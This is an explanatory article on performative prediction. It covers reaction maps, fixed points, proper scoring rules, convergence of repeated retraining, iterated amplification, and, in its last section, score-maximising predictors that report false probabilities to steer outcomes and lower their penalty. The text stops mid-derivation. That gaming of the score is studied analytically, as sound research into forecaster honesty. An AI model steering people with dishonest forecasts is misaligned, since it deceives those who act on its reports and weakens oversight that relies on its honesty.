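# Performative prediction and self-fulfilling fixed points: predictors whose answers change what they predict

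## Predictions that affect their own outcome

Some predictions change the thing they predict. A forecast of heavy traffic can keep drivers at home, so the road stays clear. Other forecasts come true only because someone made them. Machine learning researchers call both kinds performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where it describes statements such as "I apologize", which a person makes to perform an apology rather than describe one.

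A well-measured case occurred in Los Angeles in July 2011, when a bridge reconstruction closed ten miles of Interstate 405 for a weekend. More than half a million vehicles use that stretch on an ordinary summer weekend. The mayor warned of "an absolute nightmare", another official coined the word "Carmageddon", and the press repeated both for weeks. But *Carmageddon in Los Angeles* (Taylor and Wachs, 2014) found less traffic than on ordinary weekends on virtually every likely detour, with measurable drops more than 50 miles away. The Los Angeles Times' *In ‘Carmageddon,’ some see road map for the future* reported that the state counted 55,000 vehicles on one stretch of the eastbound 101 freeway, down from 75,000.

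The closure itself took some cars off the road, so the warnings did not cause the whole drop. But a closure alone should have pushed drivers onto the streets beside the freeway, and most of those streets were quieter too. When the same freeway closed again a little over a year later, officials toned the warnings down, and traffic on the neighbouring streets rose substantially. The comparison is imperfect because drivers also remembered the first weekend. Even during that first weekend, people drove more as they learned the roads were clear.

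A navigation service can make its own prediction wrong. If it tells everyone leaving a concert that the back road is fastest, enough of them may take that road to slow it down and make another route faster.

### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions

A warning that prevents the predicted traffic jam is self-defeating, or "self-negating" in much of the literature. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, Levmore (2026) gives the example of a teacher who tells a student that they will probably fail a test. The student works harder and passes, which makes the teacher look like a poor forecaster.

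A self-fulfilling prediction, by contrast, raises the chance of the outcome it predicts. Levmore argues that if the Federal Reserve predicts a recession, firms build fewer factories, and a recession becomes more likely than it was before the announcement.

Predictions made in hospitals can be self-defeating or self-fulfilling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two clinical models. One estimates the chance that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted. A high estimate leads staff to arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays out of hospital. The other estimates the chance of death. A high estimate can lead clinicians to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies.

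The mortality model is more worrying for anybody who judges forecasters by their record. Follow-up care makes the readmission model look worse than it is, so somebody will probably investigate. The mortality model looks accurate, and the outcome data can't contradict its forecast because nobody observes what would have happened to the patient under continued treatment. Levmore would test forecasters in a black box, without announcing their forecasts, so that nobody can react. That is a good test of whether a forecaster understands the undisturbed world, but it doesn't show whether an answer will still be true after people have read it.

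### The reaction map and its fixed points

A forecaster announces a probability p for a yes-or-no event, such as a traffic jam on a certain freeway on Saturday. People hear the forecast and adjust, so the event's true probability depends on p. The *reaction map* is the function f that takes the announced probability p to the true probability f(p).

An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose

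f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

If the forecaster announces a zero chance of a jam, the true chance is 60 percent. Announcing 90 percent makes many drivers stay at home, and the true chance falls to 15 percent. Announcing 60 percent, the correct figure when drivers expect no jam, lowers the true chance to 30 percent, so all three announcements turn out to be false.

One announcement stays accurate after drivers react to it. Setting f(p) = p gives 1.5p = 0.6, so p = 0.4. If the announced chance of a jam is 40 percent, enough drivers change their plans to make the actual chance exactly 40 percent. A prediction with f(p) = p is a *fixed point* of the reaction map, or a self-consistent answer.

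In this example, the forecast is self-defeating because f falls as p rises. For a self-fulfilling forecast, f rises with p. If a forecast has no influence on the outcome, f is constant, and that constant is the only fixed point. This is ordinarily the case in weather forecasting, since the forecast does not affect the rain.

So a true forecast can exist even when the problem is "self-defeating", though economists once doubted this. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. A survey of the same name (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and thereby invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a public forecast can allow for its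 own effect, and that some forecast will come true after publication whenever the reaction map is continuous.

Perdomo and colleagues use a more general map than f, from the parameters of a predictive model to the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. In their example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to applicants its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default. The reaction map for a single probability is the special case in which the model is one number and the data are one event.

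### Honesty

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) take reporting a fixed point as the standard of honesty for forecasts that affect their own outcome. The announced probability must match what the forecaster believes given that they have announced it. In the traffic example, 40 percent is honest and 60 percent is not, even though 60 percent would be correct if nobody expected a jam.

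This choice is practical because someone who reads a forecast lives in the world where the forecast exists. The reader can plan around p if it equals f(p), but can conclude very little from p if the two can be far apart.

An honest answer under this definition is not necessarily a good one. For example, a death forecast that comes true because doctors acted on it can be a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge this, and would ideally want a very capable predictor not to consider its influence on the world at all. Their f also usually represents the forecaster's beliefs rather than the facts. The two coincide if the forecaster knows how people will react, but a badly informed forecaster can be honest and wrong.

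Oesterheld and colleagues use "self-fulfilling" for any fixed point. In ordinary usage, a forecast is self-fulfilling only if it helps cause what it predicts, so a forecast that the sun will rise is true but not self-fulfilling. Here, "self-fulfilling" has its ordinary sense, and "fixed point" or "self-consistent" refers to any forecast that is true once announced.

### Proper scoring rules

The usual way to get honest forecasts from a person or a machine is to score each forecast after the outcome is known, but a poorly chosen score can reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p, and the penalty is the distance between p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true chance is 60 percent, the expected penalty is 0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p, or 0.6 − 0.2p. This is lowest at p = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty.

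A *proper scoring rule* removes that temptation. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to devise a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. A rule is proper if, whatever the true probability q, no report earns a better expected score than q itself. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Two such rules matter most, here written as penalties, so that lower is better:

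| Rule | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | (1 − p)² | p² |
| Log score | −log p | −log(1 − p) |

(Some authors flip the signs and maximise. Oesterheld and colleagues do, while Waghmare and Ziegel minimise. Nothing of substance depends on it.)

The proof that honesty is optimal under the Brier score assumes that the event has probability q whatever the forecaster says, so f is constant.

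1. The expected penalty for announcing p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².
2. Multiplied out and regrouped, this equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q).
3. The term q(1 − q) does not contain p, and (p − q)² is zero at p = q and positive everywhere else, so the forecaster should announce q.

With q = 0.6, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.24, and a report of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.33. The log score's expected penalty is also lowest at p = q, because its slope, (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it.

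The Brier and log scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier penalty is at most 1, while the log penalty has no upper limit. If a forecaster gives 99 percent to an event that doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.98 under the Brier score and about 4.6 under the log score (with natural logarithms). At 99.9 percent, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.998, while the log penalty rises to about 6.9.

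Step 3 relies on the assumption that the forecaster cannot affect q(1 − q). If the announcement changes the probability, q becomes f(p), and both terms depend on p. A forecaster can then lower the expected penalty by being accurate or by making the event easier to predict, and these two aims can conflict.

### The same score in language models

Developers also use the log score as the loss for pretraining language models. The model reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Engineers call this the cross-entropy loss, and *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) sets out the equivalence step by step.

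*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains why language models are usually trained with the log score. It is the only proper rule, up to rescaling, that depends only on the probability given to what happened. With many outcomes, the Brier score also depends on the probabilities of everything that did not happen, and there are far too many possible texts to include them all. Shao and colleagues instead scored one token at a time, and fine-tuned language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters with the Brier score in place of the log score. Someone who trains a model can therefore choose the scoring rule, at least when scoring token by token.

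The three-line argument applies to pretraining on an existing collection of text. People wrote the text before the model predicted it, so the prediction cannot change the next word, and the reaction map is constant. The map stops being constant when the model's answers help produce the text or labels it later has to predict.

### Amplification, distillation and HCH

One proposed way of training models builds exactly that dependence in. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start from a shortage of good training signals. A person can label a photograph, but cannot easily say whether an economic policy or the design of a large computer network is right. Their remedy is to let the person use the model as an assistant and then to train the model on the joint result. For a question such as "what are the largest risks in this hundred-page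 design?", one round runs as follows:

1. The human overseer picks a useful subquestion, perhaps about a single component.
2. A copy of the current model answers it.
3. The overseer asks further subquestions, reads the answers, and composes an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train the model to give that final answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
5. The overseer starts again with the new model as assistant.

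The first three steps are *amplification*, in which the overseer and several copies of the model can answer better together than either could alone. The fourth is *distillation*, which trains one fast model to imitate the slow joint procedure. At first the model answers at random, so the overseer in effect works alone. The model then learns the simple answers, which lets the overseer handle slightly harder questions, and so on. The paper describes this as the model "chases this moving target".

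They tested the scheme on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the overseer. The model learned all five, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. These results are encouraging about the procedure's stability, but they acknowledge that the tests provide little evidence about human overseers and disputed questions. Every task also had a correct answer that did not depend on the model.

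*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes imitative amplification, in which a model M is trained repeatedly to imitate its overseer. The overseer, written Amp(M), is a human who answers questions with access to M, so changing M also changes what it is trained to imitate.

If the process runs until the model matches its target perfectly, the model answers as the human would with the model's help. The answers the human gets from the model are themselves what the human would say with the model's help, and so on without end. Christiano called this ideal HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody can build the endless tree of consultations, but HCH describes what the training is supposed to approximate.

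Suppose the model predicts with probability p that the overseer's final verdict will be "yes", and the overseer sees p, or other answers based on it, before deciding. The prediction can then affect the verdict, which becomes the model's next training target. The overseer plays the role of the Los Angeles drivers, and the chance of a "yes" is f(p). If the overseer always checked the matter independently, f would be constant, while complete deference to the model would make every answer true.

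OpenAI compares iterated amplification to the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by imitating its own deeper searches. It also notes that such training reinforces an existing signal, whereas iterated amplification has to build its signal as it goes. In Go, the rules determine who won. Iterated amplification has no such independent final score, which could reveal that an answer is merely self-consistent.

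Anyone who trains or judges such a predictor therefore needs to know which answers are self-consistent. The traffic example has just one, but a forecast about a bank run can have several, since a trusted source may bring about either calm or panic by predicting it. They also need to know which of these answers, if any, training will reach, because repeatedly fitting a model to the latest outcomes and rewarding it for its score can lead to different results. If training is heading for the wrong answer, they need to know what they can change, such as the scoring rule, the question, or the way of choosing among self-consistent answers.

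## Finding the fixed points and where repeated retraining settles

### When a true forecast exists

Morgenstern's critics were right that a continuous reaction map always has a fixed point, and the proof is short for a yes-or-no event. If f(p) is the event's true probability when p is announced, the gap f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Since the gap is continuous, it must equal zero at some p, where f(p) = p.

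With more than two outcomes, a forecast is a list of probabilities that sum to 1, and the proof requires topology. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, any continuous map from the set of such lists into itself leaves at least one list unchanged. Oesterheld and colleagues use this theorem for forecasts with any finite number of outcomes. Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that the 1954 replies to Morgenstern also relied on fixed point theorems, which had only recently become popular.

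The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but it doesn't establish how many there are, how to find one, or whether the result is desirable. Its continuity requirement is also restrictive, because people often act on cutoffs. Suppose a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 70 percent, and for some students this help raises the true chance from 60 to 80 percent. No forecast for these students can be accurate, because any forecast below 70 percent is too low and any forecast of 70 percent or more is too high.

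The numbers in this example are invented, but such jumps do occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where students' actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff for extra help. Only downward jumps, like the one in this example, can rule out a fixed point. If f never falls as p rises, a fixed point exists even if f has jumps.

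### The slope decides how many

Banach's fixed point theorem gives a condition for uniqueness. Suppose that for some constant L below 1, moving the announcement by any amount moves the true probability by at most L times that amount. Any two fixed points p and q then satisfy |p − q| = |f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L|p − q|, which is only possible if p = q.

The same inequality shows that retraining converges to the fixed point. For a single probability, a round of retraining means announcing p, observing how often the event happens, and announcing that frequency next time. With enough data, the new announcement is f(p), since announcing the true frequency optimizes both the Brier and log scores once the data are fixed. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most L. In the traffic example, f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p has slope −0.5 and its fixed point at 0.4. Starting from 0.6, retraining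 gives 0.3, 0.45, 0.375 and 0.4125, halving the error each round.

Retraining can fail to reach a fixed point even when there is only one. The map f(p) = 1 − p has a single fixed point at 0.5, but a forecaster who starts at 0.6 will alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 forever. Smaller steps prevent this oscillation. If the forecaster moves only halfway from the old announcement to the observed frequency, the next announcement is 0.5.

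### The bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with several fixed points. A newspaper's AI predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the true probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points, and all three are honest answers. On the same day, the newspaper can truthfully report either that a run on the bank is unlikely or that it is very likely.

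The slope of f is 0.4 at the first fixed point, 1.225 at the second and 0.64 at the third. Near 0.1 and 0.9, then, retraining shrinks an error. Near 0.6, each round makes it about 22 percent larger. Between 0.1 and 0.6 the true probability is always lower than the announced one, so the forecasts drift down. Between 0.6 and 0.9 it is always higher, and they drift up. Iterating f from two nearby starting points gives:

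| Rounds of retraining | Start at 0.55 | Start at 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 0.454 | 0.721 |
| 10 | 0.223 | 0.827 |
| 15 | 0.104 | 0.887 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.899 |

Every forecast that starts below 0.6 settles at 0.1, and every forecast that starts above 0.6 settles at 0.9. A forecaster who started at exactly 0.6 would stay there given unlimited data, but in practice sampling error would push the forecast to one side or the other. Smaller steps don't prevent this. If the forecaster moves a fraction η of the way to the observed frequency, each step multiplies the error near a fixed point with slope s by 1 − η(1 − s). At 0.6, where s = 1.225, this factor is above 1 however small η is.

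So the initial forecast determines whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail. Retraining can lead to either outcome, regardless of which is better for the depositors or for the predictor's score. A predictor that maximised its expected Brier score would forecast a run with probability 1.

In the early rounds, the forecaster looks well calibrated even though it is on its way to 10 percent. When it announces 55 percent, the true figure is 53.8 percent, and about 7,000 independent outcomes would be needed for a gap that small to reach two standard errors.

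Someone who can measure f can find the fixed points without retraining. They can announce a range of values, record whether the event then happens more or less often than announced, and look for where the result switches from one to the other. Repeatedly halving the interval around a switch finds the fixed point to any precision. If the event happens more often than announced below the fixed point and less often above it, small-step retraining will settle there, and if the order is reversed, retraining will move away. But each measurement requires a real announcement, so to measure f(0.9), the newspaper has to tell its readers that a run is very likely.

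### Models in place of single forecasts

Most predictors give different answers to different inputs, and developers train them by adjusting parameters, written θ. The more general map of Perdomo and colleagues takes θ to a data distribution D(θ), and they write ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

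PR(θ) = E ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice, once in the loss and once in the source of the data. Repeated risk minimization, the formal name for repeated retraining, adjusts only the first. It holds the data from the last deployed model fixed and picks the parameters that fit them best:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk (PR), which is a model's expected loss on the data it produces. A model can therefore have a low PR because it changes the data as well as because it fits them.

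A biased coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference. The coin has a visible mark, +1 or −1, and both the mark and the forecast affect how it lands. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that for a coin marked +1 the model's forecast chance of heads is 0.5 + θ, and the true chance is then 0.7 + 0.2θ. (Coins marked −1 are the mirror image.) The two are equal at θ = 0.25, where both are 75 percent and the model's expected Brier penalty is 0.1875.

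The performatively optimal model has θ = 1/3. Its forecast is 83.3 percent, the true chance is 76.7 percent, and the expected penalty is 0.1833. Although its forecast is off by almost 7 points, it scores better than the model at θ = 0.25, whose forecast matches the true chance, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and settles at 0.25 rather than 1/3.

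### The convergence theorem

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues extends the slope condition to models with many parameters. It uses three quantities:

- γ, the strong convexity of the loss. As a function of θ, the loss curves upward at least as much as a parabola with second derivative γ.
- β, the smoothness of the loss. If a data point or the parameters move by some distance, the gradient of the loss changes by at most β times that distance.
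- ε, the sensitivity of the data. If the parameters move by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that distance. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must carry probability to turn one distribution into the other.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. The proof compares what retraining does after two different deployments, θ and θ′ (ignoring the boundary of the parameter set):

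1. The data after the two deployments differ by at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′.
2. By smoothness, the gradient of the average loss, taken at any one point, differs between the two sets of data by at most εβ times that distance.
3. At the model that fits the first data best, the gradient on the first data is zero. On the second data it is therefore at most εβ times the distance.
4. Strong convexity means that a point with a small gradient is close to the minimum. The best fit to the second data is thus at most εβ/γ times the distance away.

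One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, Banach's theorem guarantees that there is exactly one fixed point and that repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model. Convergence can be much slower when the ratio is close to 1. Cutting the initial error by a factor of a thousand takes 10 rounds if the ratio is 0.5, and nearly 700 if it is 0.99.

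For a single probability under the Brier score, β and γ are both 2, and ε is the steepest slope of f. The theorem's condition is then that the slope stays below 1 in absolute value. The bank run violates this condition because its slope reaches about 1.245 near p = 0.53.

The condition can be much stricter than necessary, as it is for the log score. The log score's gradient is unbounded near 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to it over the full range of probabilities. Even if the forecaster may only announce values between 0.1 and 0.9, the theorem requires a slope below about 0.012. But with enough data, retraining under the log score produces exactly the same sequence of forecasts as under the Brier score, because both scores have their minimum at the observed frequency. If a developer computes εβ/γ and gets a number above 1, the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining will converge,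 but it may still do so.

### What happens without the conditions

Perdomo and colleagues also show that none of the conditions can simply go. For each one they construct a problem in which the others hold and retraining never settles:

- **No strong convexity.** The loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is always εθ. The only stable point is 0, but retraining from anywhere else jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.
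- **No smoothness.** With a loss that has a kink, retraining jumps between 2 and −1/(2ε).
- **Too much sensitivity.** The loss is (y − θ)² and the outcome is 1 + εθ. At ε = 1 there is no stable point at all, and above 1 the parameters run off to infinity.
- **A jump in the data.** The outcome is 1 if θ is below one half and 0 otherwise, and retraining under squared error alternates between 0 and 1.

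Because a probability is bounded, the predictions in the bank run example end at another fixed point instead of diverging. At least one stable model exists under much weaker conditions, namely that the set of allowed parameters is closed, bounded and convex, the loss is convex and continuous, and the sensitivity is finite.

These results also assume unlimited data after each deployment. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence only to a small region around the stable model. Their proof requires ε to be below half the original threshold and the number of samples to grow exponentially with the dimension of the data.

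The threshold is easier to meet if the model is only partly responsible for changes in the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) finds that when a share α of the change has outside causes, the ratio falls to (1 − α)εβ/γ. In the bank example, if a fifth of the outcome depended on things no forecast could influence, the steepest slope would fall from 1.245 to just under 1, and there would be only one fixed point. But outside causes can also move the stable point between rounds, so retraining may keep following it without settling.

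### How good a stable model is

Retraining is meant to find a stable model, so a developer who cares about performative risk needs to know how far a stable model can be from an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes as a data point moves. For a single probability under the Brier score, the bound is ε. If a ten-point change in the forecast moves the true probability by at most one point, ε is 0.1, and the honest forecast and the score-maximising one are at most ten points apart.

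The bound is often too loose to be useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the stable model is the worst one available. The data point z is always at εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. With β and γ set to 1, ε set to 0.75 and θ between −1 and 1, each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ converges smoothly to 0, as the theorem implies. But the performative risk, which the developer wants to minimise, is −0.25θ², and this is highest at 0.

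Miller and colleagues therefore propose minimising performative risk directly. This is hard in general because the risk can have many local minima even when the loss is convex. They prove that the risk is convex if ε ≤ γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining, provided that deploying the average of two models never produces data that are harder to predict than the pooled data from both. For some families of reactions, the risk can be convex however strong the effects are. One example is a forecast of an election margin that keeps some voters at home and shifts the outcome in proportion to the model's parameters. In their method, the developer first estimates how the data respond to different models, then finds the model that would do best if that estimate were correct.

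Whether the optimum is desirable depends on what the predictor is for. Miller and colleagues think a good learner should anticipate its own effects instead of reacting to them. This makes sense for a firm that wants few prediction errors. It makes much less sense for someone who wants true probabilities from the model. The optimal model in the coin example overstates the chance of heads by 7 points, so that person has no reason to object that the stable model is suboptimal.

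### The credit simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated bank that predicts which loan applicants will default. They used data on 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset, with ten features for each person. About 45 percent of these people had defaulted. Applicants could manipulate three of the features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they held.

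The bank fits a logistic regression and deploys it. Each applicant then shifts the three features by ε times the model's weights, in the direction that lowers their predicted risk. This does not change whether they default. The bank retrains on the shifted data, and the cycle repeats.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large, as the theorem predicts, but it also converged at values of ε well above the theorem's threshold. In this setup γ is about 0.054 and β is at least 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence only for ε below a threshold of at most about 0.027. Only one of the values they tried, 0.01, met this condition. They also tried taking a single gradient step per round instead of refitting completely. This also converged for small ε, though more slowly, even though none of the values met the stricter condition for that procedure.

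A smaller version had two features, so the whole risk surface could be plotted. The parameters settled close to the performative optimum when sensitivity was low and oscillated when it was high.

The simulation uses a formula for applicants' behavior, so its results are evidence about the mathematics of retraining, not about real borrowers. The forecast changes only applicants' recorded features, and the simulation leaves out the effect of interest rates on default.

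### Neural networks and strong effects

Assuming that the loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters rules out neural networks. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, let the data depend on the model's predictions instead, because people usually respond to those and never see the parameters. They require the loss to be strongly convex only in the predictions, which squared error satisfies for any network architecture.

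Mofakhami and colleagues' condition for convergence is √(Cε)·M/γ < 1, where M is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to a prediction and C limits how much the mix of inputs can shift. They measure the sensitivity ε by the χ² divergence, which is stricter than the earth mover's distance. It is finite only if all deployed models lead to data with the same possible values. The credit simulation doesn't meet this requirement because each new model moves the applicants to new feature values. Mofakhami and colleagues instead simulate people who redraw some of their features after a likely rejection, as when a user edits a post that a platform's filter has blocked.

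There are two reasons for caution in applying this to language models. The log score's gradient is unbounded unless something keeps the predicted probabilities away from zero. The full result also requires the set of functions the network can represent to be convex, which is generally false for a network of fixed size. Without convexity, retraining only gets near a stable model.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that finding a stable model becomes hard almost as soon as the effects are strong enough to push εβ/γ above 1. Even with a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters, the problem is then as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. They also prove, without assuming anything about computational complexity, that any method needs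 exponentially many retraining rounds in the worst case. The difficulty comes from having many parameters. With a single probability, repeatedly halving an interval finds a fixed point however steep f is, as long as f is continuous.

### Randomising over models

Recent work by Farina and Perdomo avoids both the hardness and the need for continuity by letting the developer pick a model at random from a collection. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have had lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. They prove that a large class of ordinary learning algorithms generates stable mixtures however people respond. The only requirement is "no regret", meaning that an algorithm's average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Gradient descent qualifies if the loss is convex and the step sizes are suitable. Retraining on all past data,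 instead of only the latest batch, qualifies if the loss is strongly convex.

In the school example, retraining on the latest data alone alternates between forecasts of 80 and 60 percent. Retraining on all the data so far, after a first forecast of 60 percent, gives 80, 70, 66.7, 70, 68 and 70 percent, and closes in on 70. The oscillation dies out and the average forecast matches the average outcome. But no student in the group ever has a 70 percent chance of graduating. Students with forecasts just below the cutoff get help and have an 80 percent chance, while those with forecasts at or above it have a 60 percent chance, so every forecast is still wrong by about ten points.

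In the bank run, a stable mixture can consist entirely of false forecasts. Suppose the newspaper announces 5 percent or 95 percent, each half the time. The true probabilities are then about 8.5 and 92.8 percent, so neither forecast is a fixed point. The average Brier penalty is about 0.07, while the best single forecast for the pooled outcomes, about 51 percent, has a penalty of 0.25. The mixture passes the test easily because each competing forecast must give the same probability in both situations.

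Finding these mixtures used to require many deployments, which can be much scarcer than data. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. For convex losses, Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number of deployments to roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision. They also show that if εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the models in such a mixture gives one stable model. With stronger effects, the average may not be stable. For example, averaging the bank's two attracting forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9, gives 0.5, but the true probability under that forecast is 0.476.

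Perdomo sets a stricter standard for the case where forecasts affect outcomes but not inputs. The errors must average nearly zero even after weighting them by various functions of the input and the forecast, so forecasts that are consistently too low in one range can't cancel out forecasts that are too high in another. With suitable weights, the newspaper's mixture of 5 and 95 percent would fail this test.

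The method goes back to work on online forecasting from 2005. Before each forecast, the algorithm adds up its past errors, giving the most weight to cases similar to the present one and to forecasts near the one it is considering. It then announces a forecast that makes this weighted sum zero, or 0 or 1 if no such forecast exists. The guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. A public that reacts to forecasts is a weaker opponent of this kind, so the reaction map can have any shape. The final predictor picks a past round at random and uses the algorithm's forecasting rule from that round. Its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, about as fast as when forecasts don't affect outcomes.

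Perdomo then shows that a predictor can meet this standard and still predict poorly. Suppose the true probability is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50 percent, and one point below it for higher ones. No single forecast is a fixed point. A predictor that randomises between 50 percent and just above 50 percent passes every weighted test that varies smoothly with the forecast, but its expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible here. A forecast of zero would also be wrong by one point, but the event would then happen only 1 percent of the time, so the expected squared error would be 0.01.

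## What a score-maximising predictor reports

In the last example, a forecast of zero was off by one percentage point but still scored far better than forecasts near 50 percent. Repeated retraining would not find that forecast, because it doesn't account for how a forecast changes the outcomes.

Suppose a predictor takes its own influence into account and knows the reaction map f. It can work out what the true probability would become after each possible announcement, and it makes the announcement with the lowest expected penalty. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this predictor's report is usually false, even when exactly one true forecast is available.

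### One example under two scores

Take a fundraising campaign whose donors prefer to back a likely success. A forecaster announces the chance p that the campaign will reach its target, and the true chance becomes

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

Raising the forecast by ten points raises the true value by five. Because this slope is one half, retraining would converge to the only fixed point, 0.6, from any starting forecast.

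The expected Brier penalty is the squared error plus the variance of the outcome, (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)). With this map, the sum simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, which falls as p rises, so the best report is 100 percent.

| Announced | True chance | Squared error | Variance | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

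Announcing certainty improves the predictor's score. It adds 0.04 of error because the forecast is off by 20 points, but it removes 0.08 of variance because an event with an 80 percent chance is easier to predict than one with a 60 percent chance. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) also separate error from variance, and they describe the forecaster as manipulating towards easier problems.

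The log score restrains the predictor more, because a report of 100 percent risks an infinite penalty. The best report is about 82.4 percent, which makes the true chance about 71.2 percent. Its expected penalty is 0.638, compared with 0.673 for the honest report. This again splits into 0.038 for the error and 0.600 for the remaining uncertainty.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to get a low loss on the data a model brings about. A model can fit current conditions well, which they call learning, or it can move people to conditions that are easier to fit, which they call steering. Suppose the forecaster in the example currently announces 60 percent and considers switching to 100 percent. If donors did not react, the switch would raise the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.40, so it would be a mistake as learning. The donors' reaction then lowers the penalty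 from 0.40 to 0.20, which is less than the original 0.24.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post that Oesterheld and colleagues later developed into their paper, explains the incentive with a trader. Suppose the trader has bought contracts that pay $1 if the campaign succeeds, at every price up to 60 cents, which matches its chance of success. Buying one more at 61 cents raises that chance to 60.5 percent. The trader loses half a cent on the new contract but gains half a cent on each earlier one. Maximising a proper score is mathematically equivalent to trading in such a market, and the choice of score determines how many contracts are on offer at each price.

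Not everybody thinks steering is a fault. *Performative Power* (2022) points out that a firm that minimises its loss after deployment can push people towards more predictable behaviour, and treats this as a question about the firm's power over them. Perdomo argues that judging forecasts only by how well they match outcomes ignores the better performance that steering can achieve. In the school example from the previous section, steering happens to help the students. A forecast just under 70 percent triggers the extra help and has an expected Brier penalty of about 0.17, against 0.25 for a forecast of exactly 70 percent. A score-maximising predictor would therefore get every student help, but only because graduation is easier to predict when its probability is 80 percent than when it is 60 percent.

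A donor who has to act on the forecast is worse off, because a report of 100 percent means that the campaign can't fail, when in fact it fails one time in five.

### Why the best report is almost never true

The example generalises, and a short derivation gives the error of the best report for any smooth reaction map and any smooth, strictly proper score.

1. Let H(p) be the expected penalty for announcing p when the true probability is also p. Under the Brier score this is p(1 − p).
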